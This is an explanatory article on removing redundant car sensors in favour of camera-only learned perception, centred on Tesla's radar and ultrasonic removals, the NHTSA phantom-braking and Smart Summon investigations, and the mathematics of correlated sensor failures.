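# Dropping redundant sensors in favor of end-to-end learned perception

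## What each sensor measures and which vehicles have dropped some

Cars that steer, brake or park by themselves need measurements of the road around them. Most makers collect these with several kinds of sensor: cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and ultrasonic sensors (which measure it with sound). Since 2021 some makers have removed one or more of these kinds and rely on the rest, usually cameras, with images interpreted by a neural network, which is software that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Tesla has gone furthest, and in most of the world its new cars now measure the road with cameras alone.

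How much a car loses by dropping a sensor depends on what that sensor measured and whether any remaining sensor can measure it in the same conditions.

### Four ways of measuring a road

A camera focuses light through a lens onto a chip of light-sensitive pixels, and an image processor turns the readings into a color picture. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes cameras as the richest source for identifying objects. A camera picks up the color of a traffic light and the lettering on a sign.

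A camera does not measure distance. In the simplest model of a lens, an object of height H at distance Z makes an image of height fH/Z, where f is the focal length. A truck 4 meters tall at 80 meters and a van 2 meters tall at 40 meters therefore make images of the same height. Software has to tell the two distances apart using other evidence, such as the usual size of a van, the difference between two overlapping cameras, or the way the picture changes as the car moves. To estimate speed, it also has to work out how the estimated distance changes over time. These inferences can be very good, but if the software misjudges what an object is, it may also misjudge how far away it is.

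Low sun and oncoming headlights wash out a camera's image. Fog reduces its contrast, and raindrops, dirt or condensation on the lens block parts of it. Tesla warns owners about most of these conditions, and about poorly lit roads at night, in its *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*.

Radar sends out radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz in cars, and times the reflection to measure distance. It also measures speed directly, using the Doppler effect. A wave that bounces off an approaching object comes back at a slightly higher frequency, and the shift equals 2v/λ, where v is the closing speed and λ is the wavelength. At 77 gigahertz the wavelength is about 3.9 millimeters, so a closing speed of 30 meters per second (67 mph) shifts the frequency by about 15 kilohertz. Radar can measure this speed without identifying the object, but it detects only motion toward or away from itself.

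Darkness does not affect radar, and bad weather affects it little. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of vehicle sensors and attacks on them, calls radar effective in all weather. That is slightly too generous, since Possenti and colleagues cite work showing that water and dust on the radar's cover weaken its signal. Radar has larger weaknesses. Its resolution is coarse, so it gives a poor idea of an object's shape. Metal reflects it strongly, but wood is almost transparent to it, as *AD²* (2026) notes. Signals that bounce off several surfaces on the way back can also produce "ghost" targets, which are reports of a hazard that is not there.

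Lidar fires laser pulses and calculates distance from the time each takes to return, which is about a third of a microsecond for an object 50 meters away. Measurements from across the scene form a three-dimensional set of points called a point cloud. Some newer units also measure speed directly, as radar does, from the frequency shift of the returning light. Lidar works at night because it supplies its own light. Fog, rain and snow scatter its pulses, and mud or ice on the sensor's window blocks them. Dark surfaces absorb the light, and shiny ones can reflect it away from the sensor.

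The literature disagrees on how badly weather affects lidar. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) grades lidar and cameras "poor" in heavy rain, fog, snow or dust, and radar "very good". According to *Robust Vision Systems*, lidar should cope with many kinds of bad weather but degrade when it is heavy. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports that it redesigned its lidar to get through heavy road spray. A single grade for all lidar probably hides a good deal of variation between units. Still, thick fog impairs both lidar and cameras, because both depend on light getting through the air.

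Ultrasonic sensors are the simplest of the four. Each sends out a pulse of high-pitched sound and waits for the echo, which takes about 12 milliseconds to come back from a wall 2 meters away. They are cheap and work in darkness and fog, but their range is short, so carmakers use them mainly for parking. An echo gives the distance to an object but almost no information about what the object is. Tesla's *Limitations and Warnings* warns that other devices that emit ultrasound can disturb the sensors.

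### Redundancy and diversity

Redundancy means having more than one way to do a job, so that the job still gets done if one fails. Diversity is redundancy in which the parts work on different principles, which makes them less likely to fail together.

If a stone cracks one lens on a car with eight cameras, the other seven still work, so the set is redundant. But if all eight faced a low sun, the glare would hit them all at once. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several parts together. Replacing one of the cameras with a radar would give the car a sensor that sunlight does not affect. On a real car, the cameras point in different directions, so the sun rarely spoils all of them, though heavy snow can.

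Tesla has relied on redundancy without diversity in a safety argument. Some of its cars lacked the software that detects when the door-pillar camera is blocked, and Tesla issued a recall to add it. In *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection*, the company told owners that the cameras overlap, so the car can change lanes safely even without the pillar camera. That argument is reasonable for one blocked camera, the only case Tesla used it for, but it would not apply to weather that degrades every camera on the car.

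Redundancy depends on how many separate channels a car has for a given job, not on how many types of sensor it carries. A channel is a complete path from a source of evidence to a judgment, such as a radar plus the software that interprets it. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, points out in *True Redundancy* that sensors are often complementary rather than redundant, with each covering certain elements of the scene and software combining the parts into one picture. A car with cameras, radar and lidar may still have only one way to read a traffic light.

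### Modular and end-to-end software

Software turns sensor readings into steering and braking, and there are two broad ways to build it. In a modular system, separate programs handle separate steps. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists the usual five: sensing, perception (finding objects and lanes), prediction of what other road users will do, path planning, and vehicle control. Each step passes a readable result to the next, so engineers can trace a mistake to the step that made it. But information is lost between steps, because a perception module typically passes on only a box and a label such as "pedestrian". An early mistake can also carry through the later steps and affect steering and braking.

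An end-to-end system replaces most or all of that chain with one neural network that turns raw sensor data into driving commands. It learns by imitating human drivers, or by trial and error with a score for good driving. It can keep whatever context proves useful, but when it makes a mistake, engineers struggle to find out why. Many designs fall in between. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes a "modular end-to-end" family, whose networks keep recognizable stages.

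End-to-end learning and camera-only sensing are separate decisions, though they often arrive together. A maker can adopt end-to-end learning and keep every sensor it has. The network then does the sensor fusion, which means combining data or conclusions from several sensors into one picture. For example, ALVINN, an end-to-end system from 1989, fed a small neural network a 30-by-32 image from a video camera and an 8-by-32 grid of distances from a laser range finder.

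### Who is the backup

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation by how much it leaves for a human to do. At Level 2, driver assistance, a person must supervise at all times. A vehicle capable of Level 4, driverless operation, needs no human supervision within its operating conditions, meaning the roads, weather, light and speeds its maker designed it for.

Product names don't reliably indicate the level of automation. Tesla sells a group of features as "Self-Driving" but tells Model Y owners in *About Self-Driving* that none of them makes the car fully autonomous or replaces the driver. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, advertises its ADS 5 system as "Engineered for Autonomous Driving" but states further down the same page that it is an assisted-driving feature and requires an attentive driver.

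In a Level 2 car, the driver is the remaining backup when the sensors or software fail. This backup is only partly independent of the cameras, because eyes also use visible light, and the low sun that spoils a camera's image makes the driver squint. Drivers also look away. But they judge the scene separately from the software, so they can catch many errors that have nothing to do with light. A driverless car has no driver to do this, so it has to cope with any failure its sensors share, if only by detecting it and stopping.

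### How Tesla removed radar and ultrasonic sensors

Tesla built its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, around eight cameras, a forward radar and a set of ultrasonic sensors. It then removed the radar and ultrasonic sensors, arguing that people drive by eyesight and a neural network can too.

Tesla dropped radar first, leaving it off Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America beginning with deliveries in May 2021. The US safety regulator dated the change to cars built from April 27, according to InsideEVs. In a notice reproduced by Electrek, Tesla capped Autosteer, its lane-keeping feature, at 75 mph and lengthened the minimum following distance. It also warned that two more features might be off at delivery: Smart Summon, which brings a parked car to its owner, and Emergency Lane Departure Avoidance, which steers a drifting car back into its lane. The speed cap lasted about a year.

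Tesla also removed radar from the larger Model S and Model X in mid-February 2022, according to *After Model 3, Y Tesla Removes Radar From Model S, X* (Nedelea, 2022). This change also applied to cars built for North America. WhichCar (2022) gives the temporary Autosteer limit as 80 mph.

In October 2022 Tesla began to drop the 12 ultrasonic sensors in its cars' bumpers. The change started with the Model 3 and Model Y in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Taiwan, with the Model S and Model X due to follow in 2023, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Removes Ultrasonic Sensors From Autopilot* (2022). Tesla replaced the sensors with its "occupancy network", a neural network that estimates from camera images which parts of the nearby space are filled. Electrek's *Tesla announces it's moving away from ultrasonic sensors* shows four features marked "coming soon" for the new cars: Park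 Assist, Autopark, Summon and Smart Summon. All four involve moving slowly close to objects, which is what ultrasonic sensors do best. According to Crider in *Tesla replaces ultrasonic sensors with Tesla Vision*, Tesla promised to restore the features once the cameras matched the old performance. As in 2021, Tesla removed the hardware before the replacement software could do everything the hardware had done.

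Tesla also retired radars that customers already owned. In August 2022 it began sending older cars a software update, version 2022.20.9, that moved their driver-assistance and safety features from radar to cameras. Tesla issued a service bulletin in March 2023 and revised it that June as *Disable Front Radar Sensor* (2023). The bulletin covers 2021 and 2022 Model S cars built for North America. Technicians unplug the radar, cap the connector and change the car's configuration file to show that no radar is fitted. Tesla classed the condition as not safety-related and called the radar "unnecessary". An owner quoted by InsideEVs said the reason was that the idle unit was draining the battery. Unplugging the radar did not change how these cars drove, because the software update had already stopped them from using it.

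Radar has since returned to some Teslas to detect occupants. Not Tesla App's *Tesla's Cabin Radar* describes the unit, which sits inside the car and does not measure the road.

### What cars carry in late 2026

Tesla's approach remains unusual. Waymo (2024) announced a sixth-generation system with 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and microphones for detecting sirens, and put it into driverless service in 2026. The previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars, by Electrek's count. Waymo removed redundant sensors to save money but kept every type of sensor.

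Mobileye uses more sensors in systems that need less from the driver. SuperVision, which requires the driver to watch the road, has 11 cameras and a front radar, with optional corner radars. Chauffeur, which lets the driver look away in some conditions, adds surround imaging radars and a front lidar. Mobility Engineering's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033* reports nine lidars and five imaging radars on the driverless version of Volkswagen's ID. Buzz van.

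Xpeng, a Chinese carmaker, and the press use "pure vision" for cars without lidar, even if they have radar. ArenaEV applies the phrase to the Xpeng P7+, which has three radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors besides its cameras. Xpeng has also built a robotaxi that Autonomous Vehicle International describes as "pure vision", without lidar or high-definition maps. Huawei still uses several types of sensor in ADS 5. Internet Info Agency (2026) lists cameras, lidar and radar, although Huawei's footnotes show that some models come without the forward lidar.

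| System | Human's role | Cameras | Radar | Lidar | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model Y | Supervises | All round | None for the road | None | – |
| Xpeng P7+ | Supervises | 12 | 3 | None | 12 ultrasonic |
| Huawei ADS 5 | Supervises | Yes | Yes | Some models | – |
| Mobileye SuperVision | Supervises | 11 | 1, corners optional | None | – |
| Mobileye Chauffeur | May look away in set conditions | All round | All round | Front | – |
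| VW ID. Buzz AD (Mobileye) | None, by design | 13 | 5 | 9 | – |
| Waymo, sixth generation | None | 13 | 6 | 4 | Microphones |

A dash means that the published descriptions mention no other road sensor, which is weaker than saying the car has none.

In the most recent removal, Volvo has dropped lidar from its new electric cars and will gradually stop collecting data from the units on cars it has already delivered, according to Ханас (2026), in *Новые электромобили Volvo будут выходить без иновационной опции*. DonanımHaber's *Volvo araçlardaki LiDAR sensörü süs olarak kaldı* reports that the company will also compensate EX90 and ES90 owners for lidar-based features it no longer plans to provide. Those owners are mostly losing features they were promised but never received, whereas the Teslas that lost radar were already using it.

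## The case for removing a sensor, and what followed

In September 2016, Fortune (2016) reported that Tesla was moving toward radar as the primary sensor for Autopilot. By April 2021, Tesla was telling investors in a quarterly report that radar was "becoming unnecessary earlier than expected" (quoted in The Driven, 2021).

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, gave the fullest public defense of the change in June 2021, at a workshop of a large computer vision conference. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and Ashok Elluswamy, its vice president for AI software, have made parts of the same case. Some of their arguments are good, but others are better reasons for never putting lidar on an affordable car than for removing a radar that was already there.

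### When radar and cameras disagree

"When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" Musk asked in a post of April 10, 2021, reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk Shares A Bit More Detail About Tesla FSD’s Pure Vision* (2021). His answer was vision, because it is much more precise. Suppose the radar reports an obstacle and the cameras show an empty road. If the software always follows the cameras, the radar changes nothing and can be removed, but if it sometimes follows the radar, it will sometimes brake for things that are not there. The radar is therefore useful only if the software can tell when the radar is right.

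Tesla's specific problem with automotive radar was its poor vertical resolution. Radar can barely tell how high up an echo comes from, as Yoney (2021) explains in *Watch Tesla Vision Development Explained By Company's AI Guru*. From 100 meters away, a radar mounted half a meter off the ground detects an overpass 5 meters above the road at only 2.6 degrees above the horizontal. A truck stopped under the overpass is at the same distance. The Doppler shift does not separate the two either, because both are stationary and the car approaches them at the same speed.

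Manhole covers cause similar trouble. According to *Tesla Vision*, one viewer's notes on Karpathy's talk, a cover can return a stronger signal than the car ahead and set off emergency braking. Software can avoid these false alarms by discounting echoes from stationary objects, but those include stopped trucks.

Karpathy told the workshop that vision was becoming something like 100 times better than radar, and that a sensor so much weaker mostly contributes noise. The passage, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Gives A Keynote At CVPO 2021 Workshop*, does not explain what he was measuring, but his point holds if one takes the number at face value. A standard way to combine two measurements is to weight each by the inverse of its squared error. Suppose the cameras typically misjudge a distance by 1 meter and the radar by 10, which makes the radar 100 times worse in squared error.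 The combined estimate is then typically off by 0.995 meters, half a percent better than the cameras alone. That gain does not justify adding a part to a car, and a small bug in the combining software would erase it.

But that ratio will not hold in all conditions. If fog raises the cameras' error to 20 meters and leaves the radar's at 10, the combined error is 8.9 meters, less than half the error of the cameras alone. This assumes that the two errors are independent and that the software detects that the cameras have gotten worse, which is hard to do.

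Other engineers have answered Musk similarly. Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025) quotes Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur, who objected that software can combine two sensors' data into a better estimate than either gives, so neither has to outvote the other. Speaking to Templeton (2022) for *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors*, Jesse Levinson, a co-founder of the robotaxi company Zoox, agreed that more sensors mean more work and more noise but considered both worth it. Even Electrek, which is very critical of Musk in its article, accepts that badly combined data adds noise. The argument from disagreement therefore mostly concerns how well a particular company can combine a particular radar with its cameras. Whether the radar is then worth its false alarms depends on how many real hazards it catches that the cameras miss.

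Musk conceded part of this in private. Electrek's *Tesla engineers tried to convince Elon Musk not to give up radar* quotes a May 2021 message he sent to the publication, in which he wrote that "vision with high res radar would be better than pure vision" but that no such radar existed. Electrek's editor replied with examples of high-resolution radars and got no answer. Musk was not contradicting himself, since he maintained in the same exchange that the radar Tesla had made its cars less safe. He has since made a broader claim in public, writing in August 2025 that lidar and radar reduce safety because of "sensor contention", with no exception for better radars.

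Some Tesla engineers had wanted to keep the radar. Former employees told the Washington Post that colleagues warned that raindrops or bright sun could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. The newspaper also reported more crashes and near misses after the removal, in a passage reprinted in InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*. The reporting relied on interviews with nearly a dozen people, and the passage gives no crash rates, so it is useful testimony but weak evidence of how much crashes and near misses increased.

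More details may become public. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, demanded the communications and test records behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" as part of its investigation of crashes in glare, fog and dust. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* says the document almost certainly shows radar detecting what cameras miss, but this is a guess based on the document's title.

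### How radar helped train its replacement

A network learns to judge distance and speed from images by training on examples labeled with the correct answers. Tesla needed an enormous number of these examples. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) describes how the company obtained them, using radar at several stages.

Tesla's engineers first wrote "triggers", rules for picking out clips from customers' cars that might help train the network. Triggers included a car entering a tunnel and a disagreement between camera and radar. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* gives the number of triggers as 221.

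Tesla then labeled the clips on its own computers, using networks too large to run in a car, together with radar readings and human reviewers. Labeling after the fact is much easier. If a vehicle disappears into a cloud of dust and comes out the other side, the software can use both ends of the clip to work out where the vehicle was in between. Tesla trained a smaller network on these labels and sent it to customers' cars in "shadow mode", where it ran without controlling anything. Tesla compared its output with that of the older software, the radar and the driver, and used the errors to improve the next training set. After seven rounds, Tesla had a million ten-second videos containing six billion labeled objects.

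So radar helped label the training data for the network that replaced it. A noisy sensor can be useful for labeling, where the software has time to review the whole clip and discard false echoes, and still cause problems in a car that has to decide immediately. But removing radar has a drawback that the summaries of the talk do not mention. Without it, a car cannot flag moments when radar and cameras disagree, which was one of Tesla's ways of finding the cameras' mistakes. A few test cars with radar could still flag these disagreements, though they would encounter fewer rare situations than a million customers do.

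Karpathy showed several comparisons between the old and new systems. In one, the car ahead braked hard. The radar lost track of it and had to pick it up again, while the new network followed it throughout. In another, a Tesla approached a stopped vehicle at speed. *Tesla Vision* reports that the old system detected the vehicle at 110 meters and that the new one started slowing at 180. At 70 mph, a car covers those extra 70 meters in about 2.2 seconds. Karpathy also reported that the new system had better precision (the share of reported objects that are real) and recall (the share of real objects that the system reports).

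Later that summer, at a Tesla recruiting event, he showed speed estimates from two camera networks plotted against radar readings. According to the Chinese car publication 42HOW, the network that used single images was often far off, while the one that used video stayed very close to the radar. This is good evidence that cameras can measure speed in ordinary driving. It also slightly weakens the claim that radar is mostly noise, since Tesla was judging the cameras' accuracy by comparing them with radar.

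All the comparisons with the old system are weak because Tesla chose the clips and because two things changed at once. The new system dropped radar, but it also had a much better camera network, trained on far more data. The gain could have come entirely from the better network, and adding radar back might have improved the results further or made them worse. To find out, Tesla would have had to run the new network with and without radar, and none of the published accounts of the talk describes such a test.

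*Tesla Vision* also gives a crash rate for the old system, one per 5 million miles, but none for the new one, which had then covered 15 million miles, 1.7 million of them on Autopilot. Even a record with no crashes would have meant little at that stage. If the old rate refers to miles on Autopilot, a system only as safe as the old one would average 0.34 crashes in 1.7 million miles and have a 71% chance of having none.

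### Cost, supply and driving by eye

Karpathy returned to the subject in a 2022 interview, after he had left Tesla, and this time talked more about the work and expense of engineering a car with more sensors. Templeton, a longtime writer on self-driving cars, summarizes his points. A carmaker has to buy, install and calibrate every sensor, and update its software when suppliers change their parts. Each sensor's data needs its own code, and maintaining that code takes engineers' time away from improving the cameras. A shortage of one sensor can delay production of the whole car.

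These costs matter more to a carmaker than to a robotaxi company. Templeton estimates that each part adds two to five times its own cost to a car's list price. A robotaxi earns fares all day, so it can pay off sensors that a private buyer couldn't afford. In *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Miller estimates that the sensors and computers on a 2019 Waymo cost perhaps more than $100,000, against about $2,000 for Tesla's camera-based equipment. That gap explains why Tesla never used lidar, but it is a poor guide to what Tesla saved by removing one forward radar.

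In posts that Teslarati reproduced, Musk called sensors a "bitstream" and noted that cameras deliver far more bits per second than radar. He argued that radar must improve the signal enough to justify the trouble of integrating it. That is a sensible test for keeping a sensor, but bit rate is a poor measure of a sensor's usefulness. Most of a camera's bits describe sky, asphalt and the color of other cars, while radar directly measures the closing speed of the vehicle ahead, which is a single number.

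The best-known argument is that people drive by sight. According to Miller, Karpathy told an audience in 2019, "You were not shooting lasers out of your eyes." Tesla North's *Tesla AI Chief* (2026) reports that Elluswamy made a related claim early that year, calling self-driving "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem" and saying that the cameras already provide enough information.

Human drivers prove that light carries enough information to drive as well as people do when a human brain interprets it, but not that a given camera and computer can do the same. Templeton compares the argument from human drivers to designing aircraft with flapping wings because birds have them. Eyes also differ from cameras in having separate cells for dim light, as Miller points out.

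Karpathy's account of where the safety gains would come from is more persuasive. In his slides, he described a human driver as slow to react, unable to look in every direction and prone to checking Instagram. A computer with eight cameras can drive more safely than that person without seeing any better. Elluswamy's claim is harder to defend, because if low sun saturates part of an image, the details there are lost and no network can recover them.

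Tesla also argues from the size of its fleet, since sensors cheap enough to go on every car let every car collect training data. By 2019 Tesla had over a billion miles from cars with Autopilot and Waymo had about 10 million, according to Miller. Kilian Weinberger, a computer vision researcher at Cornell, told IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* that the extra data makes Tesla's choice understandable, but that more data brings diminishing returns because some situations happen only once. Marc Pollefeys of ETH Zurich told the magazine that making ten times fewer mistakes takes a "gigantic effort". The fleet argument supports using any sensor cheap enough for every car, and that included Tesla's radar, which the company had been fitting to every car it sold.

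Another, less flattering explanation is that Tesla could not get enough radars. Carmakers were short of chips throughout 2021. 42HOW reports that the Chinese makers Li Auto and Xpeng ran so low on radar chips later that year that they delivered cars first and fitted the radars afterward. The timing of Tesla's change fits this explanation, as does the state of its first cars without radar, which reached customers with some features limited or switched off. Yoney reported that these included emergency braking and that Tesla lost a safety award, at least temporarily, because of the change. If Tesla had been free to choose when to drop radar, it would probably have waited until the software was ready.

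42HOW nonetheless doubts that the shortage was the cause. It traces 14 months of work on the camera software before the removal and notes that Tesla's Shanghai factory was still fitting radar in December 2021. The Shanghai evidence is ambiguous, because a company short of radars might send the ones it had to a single factory. Tesla's decision in 2022 to switch off radars that customers already owned is better evidence, because a shortage can't explain it. Most likely, Tesla meant to drop radar anyway and the shortage, if it mattered, brought the date forward.

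Karpathy predicted in 2022 that other companies would eventually drop their extra sensors too, but few have. In an interview for *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025), Waymo's vice president of onboard engineering defended lidar and radar as important to safety "under all conditions". The American electric carmaker Rivian is developing its own lidar and radar alongside cameras, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Rivian CEO RJ Scaringe*. Volvo is the main recent example supporting Karpathy's prediction, but although it has moved away from lidar, it is not attempting to drive on cameras alone.

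### Phantom braking after the radar went

Complaints about phantom braking, which is sudden slowing with no obstacle ahead, began to climb in November 2021, about half a year after Tesla started selling cars without radar. NHTSA had 99 complaints by the end of the year and 314 by February 16, 2022, when it opened investigation PE22002. If radar was causing false alarms, removing it should have reduced phantom braking instead.

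NHTSA closed the case on June 29, 2026. Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints from owners, and Tesla had 25,731 reports of its own. Typically, a car on the highway lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is firm braking, at about a third of a g. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, and NHTSA identified no crashes.

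Many of the complaints described sunny days with shadows on the road. Shadows cause problems for cameras but do not affect radar, so Tesla may have traded one source of false alarms for another. NHTSA reports only that Tesla's data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with" the change from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Its summary gives no separate rates for cars with and without radar, although the 2021 model year included both. Complaints also rose around a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage, so some of the increase probably came from owners learning where to complain.

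Tesla released software updates targeting the false braking in February and March 2022. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla achieved this decline without putting the radar back, which is the best evidence in its favor because it shows that false braking was not a permanent consequence of relying on cameras.

The fall in false alarms took longer than the dates of the updates suggest. If the yearly figures count complaints to NHTSA, as seems likely, about 800 of the 1,182 arrived between the opening of the case and the end of 2023. In late 2022, Templeton still found many owners saying that false braking was much more common in cars without radar. Later improvements may have done more than the two early updates, and some owners may have stopped reporting the problem. Fewer false alarms also do not by themselves show better perception, because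 software can brake less often for shadows by requiring more evidence before it brakes for anything. Ruling that out would require figures on whether the cars began to miss more real hazards, which NHTSA's summary does not include.

NHTSA closed the case because the hazard it had seen was low, but said that closing it did not mean there was no defect. The case suggests that removing the radar did not cure false braking, although Karpathy's argument implied it would. The removal may have made the problem worse for a year or more before software fixed most of it.

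### Parking-lot crashes under Smart Summon

Smart Summon drives through parking lots at low speed, so it should be a good place to look for the effects of removing ultrasonic sensors. In the current version, which Tesla calls Actually Smart Summon, the owner watches from outside and can stop the car by releasing a button in a phone app. NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24033, in January 2025 after reports of cars hitting posts and parked vehicles. NHTSA's *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025) lists 16 crashes up to that point.

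By the time NHTSA closed the case in April 2026, the total had grown to 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, with no injuries. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) reports these out of millions of sessions. Even if there were only two million, fewer than one session in 12,000 would have led to a reported incident. The cars most often hit parking gates, neighboring vehicles and short bollards, usually early in a session, when the owner could not see all of the surroundings in the app.

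In two of the crashes, snow partly or fully covered the forward cameras. The software did not detect the blockage, and the cars drove into parked vehicles. An ultrasonic sensor in the bumper might have detected those vehicles, unless snow had covered it too.

The investigation cannot show whether ultrasonic sensors would have helped overall. It covered about 2.6 million cars from model years 2016 to 2025, some built with the sensors and some without, and NHTSA published one total for all of them. In *Information Request ID PE24033-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for each car's build date and hardware version but did not ask directly whether it had ultrasonic sensors. NHTSA could have used the build dates to roughly separate the two groups, since Tesla began leaving the sensors off in October 2022. A fair comparison would also require knowing whether Summon still used the sensors on the cars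 that had them, which NHTSA does not address.

Tesla responded with six software updates. Four dealt with detecting blocked cameras. A fifth, in February 2025, improved the occupancy network so that cars would react better to moving gates. The last, in November 2025, added object detections from a separate neural network.

That last update gave the cars some redundancy in software. If one network misses a bollard, the other may detect it. But on cars without other sensors, both networks presumably depend on the same cameras, so snow on the lens can make both fail. NHTSA closed the case because the incidents were few and minor. It did not publish incident counts from before and after each update, so readers cannot tell how much the second network helped.

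## Calculating what an independent sensor is worth

A second sensor prevents a miss (a real hazard that goes unreported) only if it works when the first one fails. Its value therefore depends more on how often both are wrong together than on how often it is wrong overall.

### Two channels and one hazard

Suppose a car has a camera channel and a radar channel, and each misses a hazard with probability p, here one in 10,000. If their errors are independent, the radar is no more likely to miss a hazard that the cameras missed than any other, so both miss with probability p², or one in 100 million. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes this argument for giving a driverless car two separate sensing systems, but assumes they are independent.

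To allow for shared errors, let X₁ equal 1 when the cameras miss a hazard and 0 when they don't, and let X₂ do the same for the radar. The average of X₁X₂ is the probability that both miss. Subtracting p² gives the covariance, which is zero if the errors are independent. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, each √(p(1 − p)), gives the error correlation ρ. Rearranged, this becomes:

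P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at one in 10,000, p² is 0.00000001. Even a correlation of 0.01 adds about 0.000001, or 100 times p². The two channels together then miss about one hazard in 990,000. At a correlation of 0.6, they both miss about one in 17,000, so adding the radar removes only 40% of the cameras' misses.

Dividing the formula by p gives the probability that the radar misses a hazard the cameras have already missed. This is p + ρ(1 − p), which is almost exactly ρ when errors are rare. At a correlation of 0.6, the radar fails in about 60% of the cases where the car needs it as a backup, however low the average error rate of the two channels is.

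Two sensors' errors can be correlated even when the sensors share no parts or physical principle, because some situations are hard for both. Suppose one hazard in 1,000 occurs in a blizzard, where each channel misses one in ten, and neither channel ever misses in other weather. Each still misses one hazard in 10,000 overall. Even if their errors are independent within the blizzard, both miss one blizzard hazard in 100, or one hazard in 100,000 overall. That is a thousand times p², the rate expected if their errors were independent overall, and the correlation is 0.1.

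*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) allows some dependence between two channels. It requires only that they miss together no more than c times as often as p² predicts, for some constant c. In the blizzard example, c would have to be 1,000, which leaves little of the benefit of a second channel.

### How much testing independence saves

If a system misses each hazard with probability p, its chance of getting through N hazards without a miss is (1 − p)^N. To show with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below p, a tester needs enough hazards to bring that chance down to 5%. This takes about −ln(0.05)/p, or roughly 3/p, hazards. Showing a miss rate below one in 100 million therefore takes about 300 million hazards without a miss.

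If the car has two independent channels, the tests only need to show that each misses fewer than one in 10,000 encounters. Keeping 95% confidence overall requires 97.5% confidence in each test. This raises the multiplier from 3 to 3.7, so each channel needs about 37,000 encounters. Together, the two tests need about 4,000 times fewer encounters than the direct test.

The international standard ISO 21448, which covers hazards from sensors and software that work as designed but not well enough, allows this kind of saving. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) stress that the channels must share no failure modes, or the statistics must account for the dependence. They also doubt that a fully independent channel for a function as complex as automatic emergency braking is usually affordable.

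Even a slight correlation between the channels' misses removes most of the saving. With a correlation of 0.01, two channels reach a joint miss rate of one in 100 million only if each misses about one in a million, which takes 3.7 million encounters per channel to show. With a correlation of 0.6, each channel has to be almost as good as the whole system, and testing it takes about 220 million encounters.

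A maker therefore has to show that the correlation is low. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) calculated what that takes in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. To get most of the benefit, the correlation must be no larger than about p itself, or 0.0001 here. A correlation measured on N cases has a sampling error of about 1/√N, so even if the true correlation is exactly zero, showing that it is below 0.0001 takes about 2.7/p², or 270 million encounters. Testing the whole system directly takes only slightly more, because independent channels should miss together once in 100 million hazards, which is too rare to check with a small sample.

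Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when the required reliability is very high. They also found subjective arguments for independence too weak to fill the gap. Car engineers who assume independence have to rely largely on design arguments. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of channels that use different sensors and are trained on separate data. Where engineers can identify a common cause of failure, it recommends modeling the dependence explicitly.

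Gottschalk and colleagues also estimated the cost of testing a car's perception directly. Germany had four road deaths per billion kilometers in 2019. They required software 10 to 100 times safer than that, allotted between a tenth and half of the remaining risk to perception, and counted one camera frame for every 1 to 10 meters driven. The test would need between 1.5 trillion and 23,000 trillion labeled frames. At 5 to 90 minutes of human work per frame, labeling would cost between €1.16 trillion and about €518,000 trillion, compared with Germany's 2019 economic output of €3.5 trillion. (Their text gives a tenth of the higher labeling cost, but their table and the multiplication support the figure here.)

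Several of these inputs are guesses, as the authors say, so the two ends of the range differ by a factor of more than 400,000. The low end is more informative because it is already infeasible. Two independent networks would reduce it to 52 million frames, which would cost about €40 million to label. A correlation of 0.01 between them would raise that to 36.9 billion frames and about €29 billion. Automatic labeling like Tesla's would be far cheaper, but labels derived from the cameras under test can repeat the cameras' mistakes.

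### Separately built software makes the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, is a classic test of independence in hand-written software. At the time, engineers were proposing to have several teams write versions of the same critical program and decide the output by vote, on the theory that the teams would make different mistakes.

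Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

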